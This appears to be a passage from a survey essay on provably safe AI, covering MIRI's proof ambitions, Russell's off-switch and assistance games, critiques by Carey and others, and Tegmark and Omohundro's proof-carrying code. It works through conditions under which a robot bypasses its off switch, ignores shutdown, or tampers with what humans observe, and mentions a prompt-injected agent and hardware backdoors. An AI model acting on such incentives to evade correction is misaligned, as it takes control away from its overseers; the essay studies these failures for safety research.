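A sentence W that means "the system gives W a probability below one half" shows how this avoids the usual paradox. If P(W) were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and therefore of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above one half, the system would be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly one half. The system can be certain that P(W) is within any given distance of one half, but it can't tell whether P(W) is below one half.

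The loss of precision would be trivial for most purposes. A larger problem is that no computer can run the system. An algorithm that calculated P even roughly could separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones, and no algorithm can do that. Another question is how an agent should act on such probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but did not show that such agents' properties tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. Twelve years after the tiling paper, researchers were still working out the foundations for idealised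 agents.

### How certain a proof could make anyone

Even a successful proof from MIRI would not have guaranteed safety. Luke Muehlhauser argued in a 2013 post that proofs improve safety but don't guarantee it, and his main example came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that recovering a message encrypted with his system is as hard as factoring a certain large number. People called such systems "provably secure", which Muehlhauser thought misleading. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Rabin's theorem also assumes that the attacker only sees encrypted messages, and an attacker who can get chosen messages decrypted can break the basic system completely. The theorem is correct and useful to anyone designing a cipher, but it doesn't guarantee that a message is safe.

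Others in the same circle raised this point against the institute, sometimes as though its members had overlooked it. A contributor to the discussion *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* warned that the proof or its formal notion of safety might turn out to be wrong, as both still do in cryptography after decades of practice. He expected a proof of Friendliness to be harder and more error-prone, with no decades available for refining the technique. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the institute's strategy, draws on Yudkowsky's own extensive writing about treating mathematical claims as uncertain, like any other belief, to argue that a proof that an AI is Friendly should be treated the same way.

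These are serious objections to relying on a proof, but weaker objections to wanting one. Even a 20 percent chance of a fatal flaw in the proof would be far better than near-certain failure from independent risks adding up over a million rewrites. The debate should be about whether the risks really would add up like that, which critics of the ideal of perfect safety mostly did not address.

The most demanding version of the institute's position comes from an opponent, Goertzel. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he complained that he couldn't find the argument clearly laid out anywhere and had to construct it himself. In his version, anyone who creates an advanced AGI without "a provably Friendly architecture" will probably set off very rapid growth in its abilities, and disaster is then likely. Even on this reading, proof is a necessary precaution for whatever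 AI people actually build, not a method for judging every AI they might have built.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was asking for much less. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay on why he expected AI to kill everyone, he says that the alignment he calls lethally difficult isn't "provable" alignment, or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everybody. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also says he isn't arguing that anything is impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months.

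That essay can't settle what he meant in 2004, because he had become far more pessimistic by the time he wrote it and may have lowered his demands. The early texts are better evidence, and they don't support the idea that MIRI ever held the standard that the impossibility proofs refute. Yudkowsky set aside arbitrary programs in 2006, citing the same theorem that critics would later use against such hopes, and he and his colleagues set aside guarantees about outcomes in 2004 and again in 2010. The closest he came to an absolute standard was to require that an AI obey its invariant deductively through every rewrite. That requirement is strict, and talk of "provable Friendliness" made it easy to mistake for something stricter, as Metaqualia and Goertzel both did.

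The demand he did make has not been met, for other reasons. Löb's theorem makes it hard to meet even for idealised agents. More importantly, it assumes an AI with an explicit goal function, in code that its designers understand, and developers of large neural networks have neither. Yudkowsky's chapter compares early researchers who expected a trained neural network to turn out intelligent with alchemists, because they could not explain why the method should work. People later built AI systems by training them, and nobody has written down the invariant that a proof would have to show these systems preserve.

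## Russell's provably beneficial AI: a theorem about a game

Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would keep the goal its builders gave it, which left the builders to choose the right goal and write it down. Stuart Russell thinks nobody can do that reliably. He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and he wants theorems showing that people are better off with such machines than without them. He calls this "provably beneficial AI". So far, he and his colleagues have proved a result about a mathematical game between one human and one robot, not about the real world. The halting problem doesn't threaten that result, but several other findings do.

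### What Russell wants to prove

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides for a talk, Russell (2017) proposes that researchers define a formal problem F, assume that the robot solves F arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the human is better off with the robot. They would then move the framework "gradually towards reality". The robot is an "F-solver", a machine for one specified problem, and Russell presents the theorem as a goal, not as a result already proved.

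In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes the theorem he would eventually like to see proved. Given a machine with specified components, learning algorithms, and connections between the components and to the environment, and given some further conditions, the machine's behaviour would, with very high probability, be very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could manage. This would be true however intelligent the components became. Russell doesn't ask for the best possible behaviour, because computing it is almost certainly infeasible. He adds that researchers are a long way from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

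Such a theorem would cover one kind of design and leave some chance of failure, so it would guarantee much less than a general safety test. Russell also explicitly rejects the more ambitious task, writing that "we would be toast" if we had to take an existing highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it.

Like Muehlhauser, Russell warns that a proof is only as good as its assumptions. An engineer may treat a steel beam as perfectly rigid if the forces involved would bend it only slightly. Cryptographers' assumptions have held up less well, because an attacker can bypass the mathematics by measuring, say, how long a device takes to compute. Russell sees a similar problem in theorems about AI, which usually treat the machine's reasoning as separate from the physical world, although a real machine is part of that world and might alter its own hardware.

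In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reports that one version of the desired theorem holds. The robot has non-negative value to humans under certain assumptions about which human preferences it considers possible and how biased its initial beliefs are. The intuition is that a robot with accurate beliefs and the freedom to do nothing will act only when it expects to help. But "non-negative value" is an average, so such a robot can still do harm on a particular occasion.

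### The assistance game

The formal problem F is an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as follows:

- There is a set of world states, a set of actions for the human H, and a set of actions for the robot R. A known rule gives the probability of each next state.
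- A parameter θ describes the human's preferences. H knows θ and R does not.
- A reward function gives a number for each state, pair of actions and value of θ. Both players receive this same reward.
- Both players know the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires rather than copy them. If it learns that H wants coffee in the morning, it does better by bringing H coffee, but it doesn't want any itself.

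In an example from the paper, the shared reward gives H a reason to teach R her preferences, even though no rule requires her to. H and R make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. H goes first and can make two items in total. R can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose that R initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and that the true value is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, H would make two paperclips. If R expects her to act as if she were alone, it will conclude from two paperclips only that θ is above one half, and will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If H instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own output. But if R takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so H gains overall.

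Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the history of the game. This made the problem much easier, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the computation by a further exponential factor.

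The optimal pair of strategies is the best the two players could do if they agreed on everything before H learned θ. Real people and robots don't make such an agreement. A robot that took H's single staple for clumsiness would draw the wrong conclusion, and the paper warns that a real implementation has to deal with such failures of coordination.

### The off-switch theorem

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, published at a conference in 2017) shows how the machine's uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

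The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. A perfectly rational human lets it proceed exactly when U is at least 0.

The derivation splits the robot's expectation of U into two parts, the expected gain G = E[max(U, 0)] and the expected loss L = E[max(−U, 0)].

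1. Acting at once is worth E[U] = G − L.
2. Waiting is worth G, because the human blocks the action whenever U is negative.
3. So waiting beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Its advantage over the better of the two is Δ = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both positive and waiting is strictly best. The theorem relies on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the robot might be shut off at random, for example by lightning, waiting would gain it nothing.

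Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7, and deferring to a perfectly rational human has an expected value of 9. The difference of 2 is the expected loss that the human prevents.

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Good actions go ahead less often, so they contribute 9(1 − e), and bad ones sometimes get through, which subtracts 2e. Deferring is now worth 9 − 11e. When e exceeds 2/11, or about 18 percent, the robot does better to bypass the switch. In general, when acting looks better than switching off, the limit on e is L/(G + L).

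That limit shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, recounts Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. In the first version, the assistant assigns equal probability to every value of the booking from −40 to 60. In the second, the range is −10 to 90. The error limits in the table follow from the formula.

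| Robot's belief about the action | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.9) or −20 (0.1) | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| +10 (probability 0.99) or −20 (0.01) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

In the last row, asking is a mistake because a noisy line garbles one answer in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this dependence with the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also show that a designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the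 Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Asking must also not reduce the payoff. In the first example, if asking reduced it by more than 2, the robot would do better not to ask. The human also has to be the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could disable the switch and find out for itself whether the action is good before deciding, it would get the full 9, which is more than it would get by deferring to any fallible human. The paper calls this an important limitation.

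### Where undecidability comes in

The off-switch theorem is about what a player with certain beliefs and a certain payoff should do in a game with three moves, not about arbitrary programs. Anyone can check it by comparing three numbers. HaltHarm, a program in the 2021 proof, does harm if another program stops. It is not a counterexample to the theorem, because it does not choose its actions to maximise the human's payoff. Russell wants engineers to build a good player with a proof in mind from the start, so he does not need a test that picks out good players from all possible programs.

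Undecidability does limit the human. If a computer could in principle reproduce human judgement, nobody can be right about every proposal to run HaltHarm, so nobody can match the perfectly rational human, who always knows whether the proposed action is good.

A sensible person would refuse any proposal she couldn't assess, which would make her sound but incomplete in the terms used for checkers. Suppose she never approves a bad action but refuses a fraction r of the good ones. In the first example, deferring to her is then worth 9(1 − r), so the robot does better by acting without her if she refuses more than two-ninths of the good proposals. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine assistance games with cautious oversight.

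Computability also limits how closely a real machine could match the ideal player. Neth notes that updating beliefs by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and not even computable for some problems with continuous quantities. This matters because the standard proof that information is worth having assumes the agent is certain it will update correctly. An agent with some doubt about this can have a reason to refuse free information, as can one that gives extra weight to the worst case. The off-switch theorem does not allow for limited computing power, although the theorem Russell hopes for would.

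### Carey: errors in the robot's model

The theorem assumes that the robot reasons correctly from correct beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, the code contains a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

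The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5 percent of all games the code is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, more than the human can gain from the other games, since no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the faulty formula, so it treats the instruction as evidence about θ, and under that formula every value of θ favours carrying on.

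Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation where the human can give that instruction, the faulty version avoids it and the heavy loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct version shut itself down, so the robot achieves nothing. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot slightly better off.

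A defender of the theorem can correctly reply that Carey has changed its assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. One could also make the robot uncertain about its own formula. Carey answers that it would then need to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that nobody can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values. His objection seems right to me, because people want an off switch in case the rest of the system fails, and a switch that works only if the rest of the system is correct is little use then.

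Carey doesn't reject assistance games. He proposes adding a small, simple shutdown module, with code that engineers could ideally verify, which overrides the rest of the system and which the robot has a slight incentive to keep. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. Even with the module verified, it would be harder to show that the much larger system around it will leave it alone. (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, ranking deference above the robot's task.)

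### Armstrong and Mindermann: what behaviour can't reveal

The robot is supposed to learn human preferences from human behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone doesn't determine those preferences, even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her good sense and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who always carries an umbrella in the rain may dislike getting wet and plan well, love getting wet and plan so badly that she always stays dry, or care about nothing and carry the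 umbrella by reflex. More observations don't help to decide between these explanations, because they all already predict everything she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both halves of the true pair gives the person the opposite values and a planner that aims for the opposite of whatever she values. Her behaviour is unchanged, and the description is only slightly longer. Some absurd pairs, such as the one in which the person cares about nothing, are probably simpler than the true pair, because describing human biases accurately takes a lot of detail.

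A robot that accepted the reversed explanation would expect the human to block good actions and approve bad ones. This is the case e = 1 in the earlier example, where deferring is worth 9 − 11 = −2, so the robot would bypass the off switch. Nothing the human did afterwards could show the robot its mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann say this is "no reason for despair". People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. The robot needs some of these "normative assumptions" built in, for example that people usually choose what is good for them. The off-switch theorem already makes one, that the human is rational. So the objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that somebody has to supply some assumptions by hand, and that no amount of data will reveal whether they are right. Russell's wording allows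 for this with a qualification that the proof shows to be important. The abstract of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence* says that machines should be able to learn human preferences to the extent that behaviour reveals them.

### When human and machine see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but a powerful AI would probably have information that its overseers lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, gives each player a private observation and finds that the robot sometimes does best by bypassing the human, even a perfectly rational one.

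In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has some code for the job, and only the robot knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
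|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human should approve on version 2.0, where the average is positive, and refuse on version 1.0. This is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The robot does better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most that any pair of strategies can achieve.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human's information includes everything relevant that the robot knows. If the robot has all the relevant information, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, deference doesn't vary smoothly. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the human exactly which version she has makes the robot defer less often. Giving the robot less information, or letting it send the human a short message, can also reduce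 deference. But if the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again.

The robot bypasses the human only because she gets a higher payoff that way, so it can still be called "beneficial". But people reading about the original theorem might reasonably have expected the robot both to help and to let itself be switched off, and with unequal information those can conflict. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff function may leave out something the human cares about, in which case she'll want the switch to work even when the robot calculates that bypassing her would give a higher payoff. A related paper, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), studies how a robot in such a game can also have an incentive to tamper with what the human sees.

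### Whether a trained system plays the game

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined the model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human with limited rationality who may be unable to compare some outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) covers incomplete preferences of this kind, and also preferences in which no amount of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a greater one. An ordinary utility function, which gives every outcome a single number, can't represent either kind of preference.

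*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to the problem of inferring a person's goal from her actions. Suppose one action is the only best choice for her true goal and one of two equally good choices for another goal. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely and then sees her take that action, it should assign the true goal a probability of only 2/3, even if it is sure she never makes mistakes. The paper's remedy, which resembles the single staple example, is for the human to act in order to teach and for the robot to interpret her actions as teaching.

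All these results assume a robot that plays the game, but no theorem shows that a system trained in the usual way does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this gap explicit. An AI that treats its goal as settled has a reason to resist human override, but it can have a reason to accept override if it is uncertain about its goal and correctly models humans as the source of that goal. Training might produce an AI of the second kind, or one that behaves this way only in situations like those it met in training, a failure called goal misgeneralization. A developer can't tell from the off-switch theorem which of these they have. Neth likewise observes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

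Russell expected AI design to move towards his theory. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) predicted that within a decade developers would rely less on end-to-end deep learning and return to systems made of separate parts with well-defined meanings, built on logic and probability. In such a system, an engineer could find the component that represents uncertainty about human preferences and try to prove something about it. Four years later, the leading systems are still large neural networks, and nobody knows how to find such a component in them.

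## Tegmark and Omohundro: only run what carries a proof

Russell hopes to prove something about how a machine makes decisions, so engineers would have to build the machine from parts they understand. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro instead propose that computers should run powerful software, whoever or whatever designed it, only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets human requirements. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. This is the boldest claim made by any proposal that the impossibility proofs might refute.

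Tegmark and Omohundro expect some AGIs to be malicious, or to work for malicious people, and to hack as well as the best human hackers. They argue that test results are weak evidence of safety against such an adversary, because tests can reveal problems but can't show that there are none, and the adversary can manipulate evidence. Proofs are stronger evidence because no amount of intelligence makes it possible to produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

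### Code, hardware and contracts

The computer scientist George Necula developed the central component, proof-carrying code, in the late 1990s as a way to run a stranger's program safely. The owner of a computer publishes a formal requirement, and the stranger sends a program together with a proof that running it will meet the requirement. A small program on the owner's computer checks the proof before the stranger's program first runs, so the owner doesn't have to trust the stranger. If somebody alters the program on the way, the checker rejects it unless the proof still shows that it meets the requirement.

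Suppose the program adds up ten numbers stored in memory cells 0 to 9, and the owner requires that it never read any other cell. The program keeps a counter, i, which starts at 0, and repeats a loop: if i is below 10, read cell i, add its contents to the total and increase i by 1. The programmer attaches the claim that i is between 0 and 10 whenever the loop begins. The checker then confirms three things:

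1. The claim is true at the start, when i is 0.
2. The loop reads cell i only if i is below 10. Given the claim, that cell is one of the ten.
3. The loop then raises i to at most 10, so the claim is still true when the loop begins again.

These steps cover every possible content of the ten cells, and the checker never has to run the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that enforces such checks. "Provably compliant hardware" provably meets a formal specification. Examples are a plane that can't fly into buildings and a GPU (the kind of chip most AI runs on) that runs only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a device acts. Smart contracts are programs that release a payment on a blockchain only when certain conditions hold, and provable contracts extend this idea to drones, robots and laboratory machines. "Provable meta-contracts"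 govern how people may create or change the other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

They illustrate their plan with a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the plan, this attack would fail at every stage. The chips in the data centre wouldn't run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser wouldn't operate without a proof of safety, and the drones wouldn't take off without one.

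Producing the software involves four tasks: discovering a good algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI can do most of this work, but Tegmark and Omohundro have humans write the specification, with AI assistance, and don't allow AI to write the proof checker. They expect that the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would first learn how to do a task. Researchers or another AI would then use mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, to extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

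### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. If a proof has 100 steps and each step offers ten options, a blind search has 10^100 candidates to consider, but checking the right one takes only 100 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People have to understand the checker and the specification, but they don't have to read the proof.

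Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to speed up the search for proofs by splitting problems into parts. Searching separately for two proofs of n bits each takes at most 2^n + 2^n attempts, while searching for one proof of twice the length can take 2^(2n). For n = 50, that is about 2 × 10^15 attempts instead of 10^30. The reduction depends on choosing the right intermediate statement, which takes insight that an AI with good mathematical judgement could supply.

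The AI doesn't have to be honest or even reliable. Language models often make things up, but Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an invented proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same division of labour to an AI agent's actions. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a formal contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros, lets the agent send a passport only to the consulate, and permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. For each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to the contract, and a program called the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is valid. The agent's attempt to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission fails because the statement the agent would have to prove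 is false. Its attempt to send the passport to a stranger, prompted by a malicious email, fails for the same reason.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold whatever the agent is like, without analysing the AI model itself. They assume that the Airlock isolates the agent and that the formal descriptions of its tools are accurate. Their design also lets the parties enforce rules that no algorithm could apply unaided, because the agent does the hard reasoning about whether an action is allowed.

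### The argument that there is no other path

To support the word "only", Tegmark and Omohundro turn to the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, before his better-known incompleteness theorems. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which all the axioms are true. By the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of the axioms has a proof from them. (This holds for first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics.) Their argument goes as follows:

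1. If a safety property has no proof, the property is false in some model.
2. Even the largest computers have only a finite number of states, so there must be a way to violate the property.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.

The first step is correct, but the model in which the property is false may not describe any real machine. Consider a program that searches through every proof in standard set theory and does harm if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the program never does harm. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory can't prove this. The completeness theorem gives a model in which the program does harm, but only after a number of steps greater than every ordinary whole number, so no attacker can exploit it. A machine with unlimited memory can therefore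 be safe even if its safety can't be proved in the chosen theory.

This gap doesn't exist for machines with finite memory. If a machine has N possible states and follows fixed rules, it must return to an earlier state within N steps, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, someone could list every state it reaches and check that none is harmful, which would prove the machine safe. If the machine takes input, the list has to cover every input in every state. So Tegmark and Omohundro are right that every safe finite machine has a proof of its safety, provided that the axioms describe the machine exactly, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem.

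But the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. A kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Many programs, like the one with ten cells, have proofs much shorter than a check of every state, but a safe program isn't guaranteed to have one. So failing to find a proof doesn't show that the machine has a flaw, as the absence of any proof would.

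The third step has a similar weakness, because an attack can exist and still be too hard to find. Anyone who guesses a 128-bit encryption key can read the messages it protects, so a successful attack on the cipher exists. But at a trillion guesses a second, trying every key would take about ten billion billion years. People rely on ciphers every day even though, for most of them, nobody has proved that there is no faster attack.

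Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could in theory be provably safe without anyone stating or checking the proofs, but they write that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence that an adversary could manipulate. This is a good reason to want proofs. But since they count only a proof as a guarantee, their claim that proof is the only path that "guarantees" safety is close to true by definition. Their argument from logic doesn't show that every other method will fail.

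### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro write that however superintelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true of every system, even one nobody has examined, so it is reassuring only once somebody proves that a particular harmful act is impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro also write that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those requirements. They don't offer such a proof, or a formal definition of lying.

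The proposal never needs a general safety test, because compliant hardware refuses any program that arrives without a proof of safety, just as Yudkowsky's AI would refuse an unproved rewrite. The hardware would therefore reject HaltHarm, the program from the 2021 impossibility proof, unless the sender could prove that the program inside it runs for ever. In that case HaltHarm is harmless.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only programs with safety proofs, so it would also reject some safe programs. The impossibility proofs would refute a stronger promise, that hardware can run every safe program and no unsafe ones.

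Omohundro answered this objection in August 2024, in a reply to a critic. He said that people often cite the halting problem to argue that nobody can verify software in general, but that he and Tegmark don't need to, because they want people to design systems that can be verified. Yudkowsky had given much the same answer eighteen years earlier with his example of the bridge.

Tegmark has also proposed a weaker requirement than the paper's title suggests. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed banning AGI that lacks provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared this to the rules for selling drugs. The 2023 paper's problems for future research already include proving that the probabilities of bad outcomes are below specified limits, and Tegmark and Omohundro later joined a larger group whose framework centers on such bounds.

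### What a proof leaves out

The critic Omohundro was answering had a more serious objection, unrelated to computability. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear from AI happen in the physical world.

One of his examples is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the landing computer for every permitted input. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, which a short circuit could still have ruined. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software faults. On that estimate, even perfect software verification would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

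Proving that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone is harder still, because it would require predicting the sequence's effects on the human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, which was then about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect rules for how cells behave, a simulation would have to start from detailed measurements of an actual body, which nobody has.

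Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that the machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the danger and cite an attack in which somebody adds a tiny capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it lets the attacker in. They suggest tamper sensors, protected manufacturing and designs that are easy to inspect, but they list all of these as unsolved problems.

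Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have precise models of bridges, engines and circuits. Millions of bridges stand because their designers followed such models. Another participant objected that design rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stay up. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said engineers should therefore include the adversary in their formal models. That may be right, but the work remains to be done. Knowing the laws of physics also isn't enough to predict how a new virus will affect a particular person.

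Omohundro's answer about DNA is better. He accepted that AI can't yet tell whether a sequence is harmful, so he would build synthesisers that make only sequences digitally signed by a government body or safety committee, and prove that the machines can't make anything else. Somebody could specify that requirement today, but it is far weaker than what he and Tegmark described in 2023, when they imagined AI systems that would produce no biological design unless it was "provably safe for humans". Under the new plan, the government body or committee judges what is safe, and the proof shows only that the machine can't make a sequence without its signature.

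### Easier targets

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with requirements that people already know how to write down. They suggest protecting computers from intruders, securing blockchains and private messages, and verifying the systems that control critical infrastructure. They think there is plenty of room for improvement, noting that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". They also propose chips that work only in approved places and chips that stop unless a regulator keeps supplying them with digital tokens, and none of these proposals requires a definition of harm.

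Even a requirement that Tegmark and Omohundro call quite easy to specify, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, takes some care. An engineer can prove that a login program lets people in only after receiving a valid password, but such a program also lets in a thief who has stolen one. To show that attackers can't get the password, the engineer would have to model employees who fall for fraudulent emails, and would probably need unproved assumptions from cryptography, such as the one behind Rabin's system. Omohundro acknowledges the need for such assumptions and says that cryptographers simply add them to their axioms.

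Another contributor to the same discussion distinguished between proving that a program can withstand attack and proving that it won't damage anything else. The first proof requires a description of the program and what it should do, while the second requires a description of everything the program might affect. For example, an ordinary series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world. Most of the paper's easier targets call for the first kind of proof, but "never harms humans" calls for the second.

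A proof requirement built into new chips also doesn't affect old ones, and Omohundro pointed out in 2024 that a capable open AI model could run on a $90 computer. When somebody suggested that an AGI might build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, he called the issue potentially huge. His long-term solution requires every AI in the world to run on a single proven infrastructure. Whether governments could bring that about is a political question that a theorem about proof-carrying code can't settle.

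### The forecast and the record

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI could yet verify software on the scale they needed, but they hoped one soon would. They compared automated theorem proving to other fields of AI just before machine learning transformed them. A year later, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

That forecast has held up very well. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

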